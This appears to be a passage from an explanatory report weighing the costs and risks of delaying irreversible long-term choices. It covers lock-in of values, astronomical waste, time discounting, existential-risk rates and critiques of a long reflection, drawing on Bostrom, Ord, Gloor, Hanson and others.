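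Lloyd accepts that a floor has an awkward consequence. Suppose the floor is 1 percent and a bad lock-in would last 20,000 years. A temporalist today would approve of a ten-year wait that begins in 300 years, because both the suffering it prolongs and the suffering it might prevent are far in the future. People living 300 years from now with the same values would refuse, because the wait would prolong the suffering of their own contemporaries. Lloyd says that someone in this position has a reason to bind their later self. A society that bound its descendants in this way for centuries would already be locking something in.

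Lloyd's defense of temporalism also applies to less suffering than it seems to. On his account, nearness in time strengthens only the duties that moral agents (beings who can themselves have duties) have to one another. His temporalist still has a general duty to spare animals harm, but the billions on factory farms have no stronger claim than animals in the distant future. The extra urgency applies mainly to people in pain or poverty, who are far fewer.

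Most people think inflicting harm is worse than failing to relieve it. This favors waiting, because a delay only fails to relieve suffering, while a bad lock-in inflicts it. But some of the temporalists Lloyd has spoken to discount the duty not to inflict harm more steeply over time than the duty to relieve it, so in their view the distant victims of a bad lock-in lose much of that protection.

### Futures that careful people do not control

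Gloor calls a view "downside-focused" if it implies, given the facts, that people should mainly try to make bad outcomes less likely. This includes suffering-focused views and views that count inequality or frustrated preferences as very bad. As a rough guide, he thinks a view qualifies if it makes reducing extreme suffering a hundred or a thousand times as important as creating the best happiness.

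Gloor compares two possible futures. In "business as usual", things go on exactly as they are, with factory farms, disease and extreme poverty confined to Earth. In "astronomical suffering", a civilization spreads through space and creates a vast population in misery, a tenth of it in strong or unbearable pain. For illustration, he gives each future a 10 percent chance. Turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would then reduce suffering less than cutting the chance of astronomical suffering from 10 percent to 9. This holds if the astronomical future contains more than ten times as much suffering, and Gloor expects the gap to be vastly larger.

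Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where events unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. He thinks civilizations would usually not choose such futures. The causes he lists are familiar from history and include economic competition, war, hatred of outsiders and indifference. Factory farming, for example, can exist without anyone wanting chickens to suffer, as long as buyers and producers don't much care. Machines with aims unrelated to suffering might also create suffering minds as a by-product of their work, and he thinks this risk deserves weight even at a probability of 5 percent or less.

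A wait can reduce the risk of a bad lock-in more by keeping careless people from controlling the choice than by improving careful people's moral views. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that careless people will control the choice, and that they would bring about a bad lock-in half the time, while careful people would do so 5 percent of the time. The total chance of a bad lock-in is then 18.5 percent, of which careful people's mistakes account for 3.5 percentage points. Perfect moral reflection could remove only those 3.5 points. Cutting the chance of careless control from 30 to 20 percent would remove 4.5 points, even if nobody learned anything about ethics. If the chance of careless control instead rose to 37 percent during the wait, the increase would cancel the gain from perfect reflection.

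Gloor's argument is therefore compatible with waiting. He expects people who hope for a very good future and people who mainly fear a terrible one to agree on advice such as "buy more time to think". He also suggests first building limited AI systems that increase global stability and prevent arms races, without giving them a full account of human values. But he thinks the extra time is useful only if someone uses it to keep careless actors from taking over.

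The argument is weaker if much future suffering comes from ordinary futures. Baumann thinks it is unclear how much suffering lies in the worst cases rather than in average futures that still contain a lot of it, and he supports a moderate rather than exclusive focus on the worst cases. He also sees reasons for optimism, since better technology may let people get what they want without causing suffering, and few people actively want to do harm. If ordinary, fairly decent societies would cause most of the suffering through moral blind spots, better moral judgment would matter more than Gloor suggests.

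### Keeping the worst option open

Keeping a society's options open also keeps bad options open. In the comments on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, one reader calls this "option disvalue" and gives the example of losing control and bringing about a worst-case future. One reply in another exchange there is that preventing an undesirable lock-in might not always be good, because that lock-in could prevent something worse.

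For example, suppose a treaty could hold suffering permanently at a tenth of its present level. If people leave the future open instead, there is a 99 percent chance that suffering ends and a 1 percent chance that it grows to a thousand times the present level. Expected suffering is then ten times the present level, a hundred times as much as under the treaty. A person concerned only with suffering should sign unless the chance of the bad future is below one in 10,000. Someone who also values happiness might refuse because the treaty could rule out a flourishing civilization, and by their own standards they would be right if enough happiness were at stake.

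This is probably the best argument for an early lock-in on a suffering-focused view. It depends on the treaty lasting, not on present suffering. Gloor thinks a strongly downside-focused person might prefer a paradise that stays on Earth to one that spreads across galaxies, because spreading carries risks. But he thinks a small paradise would probably be unstable. Preventing changes in values and renewed competition for millions of years might take technology so advanced that the society could expand anyway.

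Gloor argues that people with downside-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction, though the same reasoning might seem to favor closing off the future by any means, including extinction. His reasons are that most other people's values weigh heavily against extinction and that cooperation between people with different values matters. He does doubt that preventing extinction from causes other than AI helps by downside-focused standards, and concedes that it may do harm by them. To prevent terrible futures, he recommends looking for measures that nearly everyone can support.

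### Whether a lock-in would end present suffering

Some present suffering can end without a lock-in, but the break-even test attributes *all* of it to the wait. The number of people in extreme poverty fell by about 1.5 billion between 1990 and 2026 without a lock-in. *Relieve the suffering* reports that only about 12 percent of people with serious health-related suffering receive palliative care, so ordinary spending on existing treatments could end much of their pain. A society can ban cages without settling the values of the far future, and Baumann thinks cultured meat could quite possibly make factory farming obsolete within a century, though he calls this far from certain. If an early lock-in would end only a tenth of the suffering that would otherwise continue, the break-even length in the worked case falls from 1,000 years to 100.

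Wild animals are the group whose suffering would most plausibly take lasting control to end, because anyone who intervened in ecosystems would have to manage them indefinitely. People also know less about wild animals than about any other group, and a permanent program based on a mistaken view of their lives could make things worse for them.

A hurried lock-in could also make present suffering permanent. Gloor's main example is a society that fixes a definition of suffering in an AI system too early. The definition might leave out minds that people would care about after more thought, such as simple digital minds comparable to insects, or animals in nature simulations run for their beauty. He adds that a near miss may sometimes be worse than a complete failure. A system that tries to create as many happy minds as possible, but misunderstands happiness, might fill the world with minds in conditions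 that make some of them suffer, whereas a system with random aims would have less reason to create minds at all.

Locking in values early could make the suffering of farmed animals permanent. Societies that keep 23 billion animals on factory farms, and slaughter more than that each year, would be unlikely to write strong protection for them into a permanent constitution. The people most troubled by this suffering therefore have the least reason to want present values fixed soon, unless they expect to write the constitution themselves. An early lock-in would, by contrast, be less likely to preserve poverty on principle, because almost every government already says it wants to end poverty.

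## Resources lost during the wait

On an impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is astronomical waste, the loss of energy and matter that a civilization spread among the stars could have used to support people.

### Lives lost per second

Bostrom puts a number on the loss in the first section of "Astronomical Waste". He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. A civilization with very advanced technology might build a planet-sized computer at each star and run it on the star's energy. Bostrom uses an estimate that each of these computers could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If simulating a brain on a computer produces the same experiences as a living brain, the number of people who could be alive at once is

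10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If 10³⁸ simulated people could be alive at once and each lived for a century, 10³⁸ lives would be lost for every century of delay. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss per second would be about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. He thinks simulating the people's surroundings would take little extra computing power.

Because many readers doubt that a simulated person would be conscious, Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of over 10¹³ lives. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) repeats this lower estimate, rounded up to 10¹⁴ a second. Before Bostrom, a paper by Milan Cirkovic had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives or more per century, but it assumed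 that people could use all the lost energy productively, and Bostrom knows of no technology that comes close to allowing this.

Bostrom argues that many people besides utilitarians should care about this loss. Someone may value friendship, beauty or noble character more than pleasure and still think that more good lives are better than fewer. The argument assumes only that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy or because it comes later. He thinks both assumptions can be relaxed to some extent.

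Taken alone, the estimate seems to support extreme haste. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, and hardly any charity could do as much good.

### Why Bostrom still puts safety first

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because a civilization can also fail to settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people today can realistically affect last years or decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He therefore advises utilitarians to put reducing existential risk far ahead of their other goals.

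Bostrom doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the resources would support the same number of people every year for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of the total, the same as a percentage point of risk loses on average. Dividing 1 percent by 10 million years gives a waiting cost rate of one part in a billion a year. Since he says "over" 10 million years, this rate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. The waits of 170 to 1,500 years given earlier use this rate.

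The same result holds when the loss is counted in lives. With ten billion people around each star, a year of delay loses 10²¹ lives, while a billion years of settlement would contain 10³⁰. A year's delay that raised the chance of reaching that future by one part in a billion would therefore save as many lives on average as it lost. Using Bostrom's figure for simulated people makes both numbers 10¹⁵ times larger and leaves the comparison unchanged, which is why he can say that the exact numbers don't matter.

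The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste puts the yearly loss lower still, at about one part in 10 billion, and credits the reasoning to Paul Christiano. The universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if its resources were running down much faster than that rate. By the entry's estimate, failing to use the universe's resources over the coming decade might lose a billionth of all attainable value, whereas a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe in that decade would lose a thousandth, a million times as much.

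Some writers also use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, which makes the argument confusing. If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, the whole future would be lost, while a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of it. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the loss from extinction and reserves "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

### Galaxies that pass out of reach

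Bostrom's estimate counts energy that goes unused inside one supercluster. Delay also shrinks the region that people could ever reach. The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region that people can still influence the "affectable universe." It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, in today's distances, and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

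The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light year every year. Because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast, by 3/16.5 billion a year, or about one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. About three galaxies become permanently unreachable each year.

Waiting a million years would put 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting 50 million years would put 1 percent out of reach. The loss only becomes serious after about a billion years, when a fifth of the galaxies would be gone. After 150 billion years, people could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but the share lost each year would be about the same. Ord concludes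 that a year of delay would make up for the loss if it improved the speed of the ships, the chance of a successful launch or the quality of what people did on arrival by one part in 5 billion.

If both estimates are right, the losses add up to 1.2 parts in a billion a year. But the loss from burning stars is probably much smaller than Bostrom's figure implies. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light. Dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7 percent of its mass as light, so a civilization that did this would get more than 50 times as much energy from the matter as stars would. The starlight that escaped before people arrived would then hardly matter, and the departing galaxies would be the main loss.

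A civilization might even gain by using its energy late. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. In about 500 billion years, background radiation will be a trillion times colder than it is now, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. People could gather resources early, store them, and do most of their thinking and living much later. Once the resources were gathered, a long reflection would waste almost none of them. This plan is speculative. Ord warns that it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such temperatures, and a group of critics that includes Hanson has questioned whether waiting would bring the gain.

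All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has the same density everywhere and at all times. Ord wrote that measurements agreed with this assumption to within about 10 percent but did not rule out the alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, people could reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and delay would put none out of reach. If dark energy instead grew stronger over time, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilization would have much less time.

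### Time preference and diminishing returns

A pure time preference affects the result more than any physical factor. A time preference of 1 percent raises the loss from each year of waiting from a billionth to 1 percent. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point then justifies only about a year of delay, instead of 10 million years.

Bostrom says that his conclusion holds with some discounting, but the rate must be very low. A 50-year delay that cuts risk by one percentage point is worthwhile only if the yearly rate of time preference is below about 0.02 percent. The forum post *The discount rate is not zero* reports that discounting is widely accepted, and even the 1 percent rate in its example is 50 times that limit.

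Ord explains in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that economists' usual reasons for discounting do not apply to well-being itself. Economists mostly discount money, because people can invest it and because later generations will probably be richer and get less from each extra dollar. Ord also reads Frederick's survey as showing that people hardly care when a benefit reaches somebody else. As the previous section explained, another question in that survey implied a discount of 1.2 percent a year. For anyone who accepted that rate, distant galaxies would be as strong a reason to hurry as living people are on many person-affecting views.

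Lloyd's version of temporalism, in which the weight of distant people stops falling at some level above zero, has a much milder effect. If the weight levels off at 1 percent and the future lasts a billion years, the later years together count as much as 10 million years at full weight. Losing a year at the start then forfeits one part in 10 million of the future's value, a hundred times the undiscounted share but still far too little to justify hurrying a dangerous choice.

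Discounting for the chance of extinction is different because it reflects a real loss. The economics paper *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that extinction risk makes people impatient in every scenario it considers, while having children can at least partly offset the impatience caused by a person's own mortality. This distinction fits well with an impersonal view, on which a new life can make up for a death but nothing can make up for extinction.

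Delay loses less value if resources have diminishing returns. Suppose the value of a civilization grew with the square root of its resources, so that four times as many stars were only twice as good. Losing 1% of its stars would then reduce its value by about 0.5%. If value were instead proportional to the logarithm of the number of stars, a civilization with 10²² stars would lose only about 0.02% of its value. If Earth alone could provide nearly everything worth having at any one time, delaying space settlement would lose almost nothing until Earth stopped being habitable.

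Bostrom considers a mild case in which diversity is part of what matters and grows more slowly as the population rises. He replies that the waste remains enormous as long as some significant part of the good keeps adding up as the population grows. This is a sound defense of the size of the loss, but it doesn't give anyone more reason to hurry, since the people who value the extra galaxies most also have the most to lose from a catastrophe.

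### Rivals who do not wait

In a footnote, Bostrom says he limits his estimate to one supercluster partly because other civilizations may have settled more distant regions by the time people could reach them. If those civilizations are on their way, each year of delay gives them another year to get there first.

This loss depends on how far away the rivals are. Suppose they surround us at a distance of *D* light years, and everyone expands at nearly the speed of light, so the two sides meet about halfway. If we start a year late, the meeting point moves half a light year towards us, and our share of space shrinks by a fraction of about 3/*D* (ignoring the expansion of the universe). With rivals a billion light years away, we lose about three parts in a billion for each year we wait. This is about 16 times the rate at which galaxies pass out of reach, but still tiny. For the loss to reach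 0.1 percent a year, the rivals would have to be about 3,000 light years away, well inside our own galaxy.

Neighbors that close would probably have arrived already if they had begun to expand long ago. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that if there are several civilizations, each could send out self-copying probes, and the galaxy should by now be full of them. Nobody has confirmed finding one. But people can't just wait until they see rivals coming. Ord calculates that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would become visible from Earth only after it had covered half the distance, and a faster one would give less warning.

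On an impersonal view, losing a galaxy to another civilization is bad only to the extent that the other civilization would use it worse than our descendants would. If its inhabitants live as well as our descendants would have, the universe contains just as much good. Rivals on Earth, who can act within years, are a much stronger reason to hurry than distant aliens.

### Whether the end has a fixed date

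The estimates so far assume that the resources run out on a date that nobody can change, so people who start late have less time to use them. Ord examines this assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought. He finds that the effect of all progress happening a year earlier depends on what eventually ends civilization.

Some events that could end humanity, such as the death of the sun or an asteroid impact, have dates that don't depend on progress. In these cases, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's standard with an extra year at the final standard, which may be much higher. Progress can cause other endings, such as a war fought with a newly invented weapon or an accumulation of bureaucracy. If advancing progress also makes the end come a year earlier, people lose a year at today's standard and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping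 a good early song on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

Delay has the opposite effect. Let *v*(now) be the value of a year of civilization at present, *v*(end) its value in the final year and *d* the number of years of delay. For a short delay, Ord's formulas in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* imply that the change in total value is about

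−(*v*(end) − *v*(now)) · *d*, if the end has a fixed date

+*v*(now) · *d*, if the end moves with everything else

If the end moves with the delay, waiting adds a little value, unless the present contains more bad than good. Some suffering-focused views hold that it does, and on those views the extra years make things worse. Someone who thinks a fixed end and a moving end are equally likely should roughly halve the loss they expect from waiting, because *v*(now) is negligible beside the value of a settled supercluster.

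The physical losses that Bostrom and Ord describe follow a fixed timetable, since stars burn out and galaxies recede whatever people do. But a civilization may not last long enough for those limits to matter. If it would collapse from internal causes a million years after it began to settle space, regardless of when it began, it would lose almost nothing by starting a year later. A delay also need not hold back everything. During a long reflection, moral thinking would continue while settlement was postponed, which Ord's simple model does not represent.

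Ord mentions a reply that moving faster would still have some value even if the end also came sooner. A civilization would gain if moving forward by a year let it skip that year's risk. The gain would come from avoiding danger, not from using the stars sooner. Ord reports that the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner reached similar conclusions with a formal model of growth and risk. Someone recommended Aschenbrenner's argument in the forum thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*.

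The loss from waiting also depends on how a civilization grows. If every year has the same value, a year of delay loses one year out of the total. If the civilization is still expanding in every direction when the end comes, its resources grow roughly with the cube of time, and the last year is worth four times the average. A year of delay then loses four times as large a share of the total, though over a billion years that is still only four parts in a billion.

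### Whether the lives would be good

The argument depends on future lives being worth living, and nobody can be sure that they would be. People thrive in a fairly narrow range of conditions, and their inventions have often had effects they did not foresee. The people who first burned coal to power factories did not know they were warming the planet. If technology keeps developing faster than the wisdom to manage it, settling ten trillion stars might spread misery.

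Bostrom answers that most people think even today's human lives are usually worthwhile, and that any civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. But a civilization that could provide these conditions might not do so, just as modern societies could easily give farmed animals better lives than they do.

However, this objection doesn't strengthen the case for speed. If future lives were only half as good as Bostrom assumes, a year of delay and a catastrophe would each lose half as much value, so the waiting cost rate would stay the same. If there is a real chance that the lives would be bad, people have more reason to take their time and improve the odds. The objection is a stronger challenge to Bostrom's second conclusion, that reducing existential risk should come before everything else, because survival alone does not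 guarantee a good future.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticizes that conclusion on related grounds. It argues that people can substantially change the long-term future in many ways besides reducing existential risk, and that an exclusive focus on this risk would be justified if likely futures fell into two groups by value with little in between. This matters for lock-in because settling the stars under values that are decent but far from the best could lose half the value of the future without counting as a catastrophe. Another year of thought would be worth the wait if it raised the expected quality of the choice of values by more than one part in a billion, even if it had no effect on the risk of extinction.

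### The largest loss and the weakest reason to hurry

The longer humanity's future could be, the more value a catastrophe would destroy, but the value lost to a year's delay stays the same unless a longer future also reaches a higher standard. Ord illustrates this with a future of a million years, the typical lifespan of a species. In that case, advancing progress by a year would be roughly as valuable as raising the chance of near-term survival by one in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival would be much easier, since advancing everything by a year might take as much effort as all of humanity makes in a year.

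*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, gives several possible lengths for humanity's future. The table shows what each length implies if every year is equally valuable and the date of humanity's end is fixed. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Length of the future | Share of value lost in a year's delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
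|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 years |
| 1 billion years, while Earth stays habitable | 1 in a billion | 10 million years |
| 1 trillion years, while stars still form | 1 in a trillion | 10 billion years |

The last row allows too long a delay for a civilization that spreads between galaxies, because about 80 percent of the galaxies would be out of reach after 10 billion years. The limit then comes from Ord's rate, a loss of one part in 5 billion per year, at which reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

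At current death rates, a year's delay loses about 62 million lives on the person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive. That is 0.8 percent of everyone who counts. On the impersonal view, the conservative figure for a year's loss is 10²¹ lives, about 16 trillion times as many but only a billionth of the total. If the choice is otherwise likely to go well, removing a percentage point of risk therefore justifies a wait of up to about 15 months on the person-affecting view and 10 million years on the impersonal view. The 15-month figure assumes that an early choice would save everyone who would die during the wait.

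The two views can also imply opposite choices at the same level of risk. Häggström points out that in some cases in Bostrom's 2026 analysis, which counts only existing people, the best option is to launch superintelligence at once even with a 95 percent chance of doom. Under the stopping rule, someone who loses a billionth of all value each year would choose immediately at that level of risk only if another year of work would remove less than about one part in 19 billion of the risk.

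## Catastrophe and entrenchment during the wait

On an impersonal view, waiting a thousand years loses almost nothing if civilization survives and can still choose freely at the end. But a war or an engineered disease could cut the reflection short, and the institutions that delay irreversible choices could themselves become permanent.

### Risks that build up and risks taken once

How much danger a wait adds depends on the kind of risk. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition, and it grows with the time people spend there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, such as a world with superintelligent AI. Delaying that step by a year doesn't by itself make it more dangerous, and may make it safer if people use the year well. The EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction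 to Bostrom.

Bostrom's heart patient faces both state risk, a small daily risk that adds up without surgery, and step risk, a much larger risk during the operation. In the stopping rule, state risk is part of the waiting cost, and step risk is the error that waiting is supposed to reduce.

According to the entry, most existential risk is man-made and man-made risks tend to be step risks, so most of the danger probably lies in transitions. If so, waiting is fairly safe. But the link between man-made risk and step risk is loose. Nuclear arsenals are man-made and could destroy civilization in any year they exist, even if nobody invents anything new.

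### How low the yearly risk must be

If people face the same risk *h* every year, their chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. At 0.1 percent a year, they have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. To keep the total risk over a 10,000-year reflection under 1 percent, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a million or less.

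People might accept more risk if reflection improved the choice enough. If 10,000 years of reflection raised the chance of choosing rightly from 50 to 100 percent, it would break even at a yearly risk of about one in 14,000. If the chance were already 90 percent, the break-even risk would be about one in 95,000.

Published estimates of the present risk are higher than any of these. Stocker reports Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction this century, which averages 0.18 percent a year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets today's risk at about 0.1 percent a year to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. From their answers, *Dispersion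 in the extinction risk predictions* derives an average extinction risk of about one in 7,400 a year until 2100, and an average for AI alone about 40 percent as large.

| Yearly risk | Survive 10 years | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (Ord) | 98% | 83% | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 1 in 22,000 |
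| 1 in 7,400 (2022 tournament) | 99.9% | 99% | 87% | 26% |
| 1 in a million (the target) | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

None of the estimates is reliable. In the tournament, 13 of 161 predictions were about one in eight trillion or lower, and the average leaves out some forecasters who answered exactly zero. The forecasts also predate most of the recent progress in AI. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that small changes in wording produce very different answers. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave 2047 as the median date for AI to match people at every task, but 2116 for AI to automate all human labor.

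Averages over a century also mix the two kinds of risk. Ord expects much of this century's danger to come from technologies that don't exist yet, so a society that postponed them would face a lower yearly risk. That risk might still be too high for a very long wait. Even with the whole AI share removed from the tournament's average, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be only about 44 percent. Natural hazards alone could use up the allowance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper limit of one in 870,000 a year for natural extinction, or about 1.1 percent over 10,000 years, though the true rate may be far lower.

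This is why Ord and MacAskill put existential security before the long reflection. At the tournament's average risk, people who began a 10,000-year reflection would be less likely to finish it than to choose rightly today if they had even odds of doing so. A ten-year wait at the same risk would add only about a 1 in 740 chance of extinction, so extinction risk counts against very long waits but hardly against short ones.

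### Whether growth shortens the dangerous period

If the present is dangerous, people might do better to hurry through it than to stop. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) suggests that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth could then raise the risk in each year but leave fewer dangerous years, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes the argument.

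Trammell and Aschenbrenner first show this in a model without any safety policy, where the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, *A*. People accumulate risk at each level according to how dangerous it is and how long they stay there, so the total is

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*

Here δ(*A*) is the yearly risk at level *A* and *v*(*A*) is the speed at which technology passes through that level. The chance of survival is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the cumulative risk. If technology moves twice as fast, people take on half as much risk at each level. If it stops, the yearly risk stays constant, *X* grows without limit, and catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its state in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would probably have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

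The first model gives no reason to think that later levels of technology will be safer. The second model adds a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. While people are poor, she gives up nothing, and the risk rises as technology advances. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so she spends a growing share on safety and the risk eventually falls. This can happen even if she cares little about the distant future. But long-run survival is possible only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before.

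In their simulation, the yearly risk is now 0.1 percent and peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving for good. A sudden jump ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Halting at today's technology for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points, while halting for a century would lower it to 59 percent and for a thousand years to 24 percent. In this model, a ten-year pause would therefore be worthwhile if people used it to remove even a 1-in-100 danger from some later step, but a thousand-year pause would almost never be.

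The model is much weaker as an argument about step risks. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments faster or slower doesn't change the total risk, though never doing the most dangerous ones lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is then ambiguous. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they add that stagnation isn't safe if any risky technology already exists, and that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. Existing nuclear arsenals are therefore a reason to avoid stagnation, but not to hurry the launch of a superintelligence.

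Other critics object to the assumption that a single planner makes decisions for the whole world. Carl Shulman, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, points out that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. A single world planner has no such fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two reasons the risk might not fall. Countries may not coordinate, or people may lock in the values of powerful AI systems before they realize that higher consumption raises the risk. In the second case, haste causes the lock-in that waiting would postpone.

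Whether waiting is better also depends on the starting level of risk. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, one reader describes a society at the foot of a "risk mountain", where staying put might be better than climbing if today's risk is low and the peak is very high. Under the model, staying put forever still ends in catastrophe, but at an annual risk of one in 7,400 this would take 7,400 years on average, and people could use some of that time to lower the peak. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the 2020 paper, finds enough strong objections to conclude that the paper should not change anyone's views much.

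Aschenbrenner's argument and the long reflection conflict less than they seem to. Ord also wants humanity to leave the dangerous period before the long reflection begins, and MacAskill expects technology to be far more advanced by then. Aschenbrenner's model is an argument against a long halt at today's level of danger.

### Preventing irreversible change for centuries

If humanity did reach a safe condition, it would have to keep everyone from taking irreversible steps for as long as the reflection lasted. Stocker thinks the incentives would work against this. A group that values being first to explore the galaxy more than a better-considered future for everyone gains by breaking the agreement. Others can foresee this, so they doubt that the reflection will ever finish, and each has less reason to keep to the agreement. He compares the temptation to the Allies' decision to develop nuclear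 weapons, which endangered humanity but may have been rational as a way to deny them to the Axis.

The survival arithmetic also applies to agreements. Suppose 200 governments could each break the pause, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The agreement would have only even odds of lasting 35 years. For it to have a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, each government's yearly chance of breaking it would have to be below 1 in 200 million.

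Authoritarian institutions could hold the agreement together, but Stocker observes that creating them is one of the choices people were supposed to examine during the reflection. These institutions would also need people to make large sacrifices for 10,000 years, or 500 generations of 20 years each. Stocker doubts that every generation would do so for people more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

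Hanson objects that ordinary life constantly produces practically irreversible change, even if nobody wants to cheat. People make many small choices that influence one another, and within a few decades the results can be so broad that undoing them would be enormously expensive. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but few governments could now afford to reverse that dependence. Stopping this kind of change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does, and Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called world government.

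In *The Precipice*, Ord warns that a world with a single point of control could raise existential risk through global totalitarianism or a permanent lock-in of bad values. He would prefer only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Defenders of the long reflection add that it could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it forbade the few that are impossible to reverse. Hanson replies that these changes differ only in cost, because people could reverse almost anything except extinction if they were willing to pay enough.

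His reply shows that the line is blurred, but not that it is useless. A fleet of self-copying probes leaving the solar system at nearly the speed of light is much harder to recall than a housing policy is to repeal. A period of reflection that banned only a short list of hard-to-reverse acts would need far less control than the one Hanson criticizes, but it would also protect less, because values could still drift towards lock-in through the small choices he describes.

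Hanson also expects that after centuries in a static world of debate about values, many people would come to see that world as proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could then prolong it indefinitely. For example, if ten blocs all had to agree, and each was independently 90 percent likely to do so, the chance of agreement would be only about 35 percent. Stocker raises a similar concern, asking why people who had managed 10,000 years of shared philosophy "would ever want to stop".

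Stocker mainly fears that the reflection would collapse, while Hanson mainly fears that it would never end. Which danger is greater depends largely on the rule for ending the reflection. If any one party can leave, the temptation to race will probably break the agreement early, but if leaving requires everyone's consent, the agreement may outlast its purpose. For a pause of a few years, racing is the only one of these dangers, because habits and institutions take much longer to harden. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

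Stocker thinks the best answer to his objections is that the reflection might be very short. By one estimate, a planet-sized computer like those in Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste could do a million times as much thinking in one second as humans have ever done. If more computation can settle moral questions, such a machine might settle them in days, leaving rivals little time to race. But people would have to build the machine first and could fall into a bad lock-in before it was finished. More computation may also not be enough, since it doesn't help if several good ways of life are incompatible.

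### Whether people think well in a static world

Another objection is that a standstill would damage the moral thinking it was meant to protect. War and trade punish some false beliefs. A firm that misjudges its customers, for example, goes bankrupt. If a period of reflection ended conquest, restrained growth and forbade the settlement of space, less would check ideas that spread only because they are pleasant to believe or because their followers shame doubters. A lack of growth would make this worse, because one person could usually gain only if another lost, and people competing for shares would have reason to use moral arguments against each other.

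People's motives might also change. Many people form their moral commitments in response to an urgent problem, such as famine or slavery. The long reflection is supposed to begin after humanity has dealt with most such problems, so the people reflecting might never develop the concern for others that drove earlier reformers. This could make them judge more calmly or become more complacent.

MacAskill's plan includes some checks. He wants a variety of societies that try out different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them, so that people's moves provide evidence about which societies are better. Critics reply that a society can attract migrants while depending on other societies, for instance by having few children and taking in adults raised elsewhere. MacAskill also suggests limiting each country's population to keep any one from dominating the rest. Those limits might close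 the borders of the countries people most want to enter.

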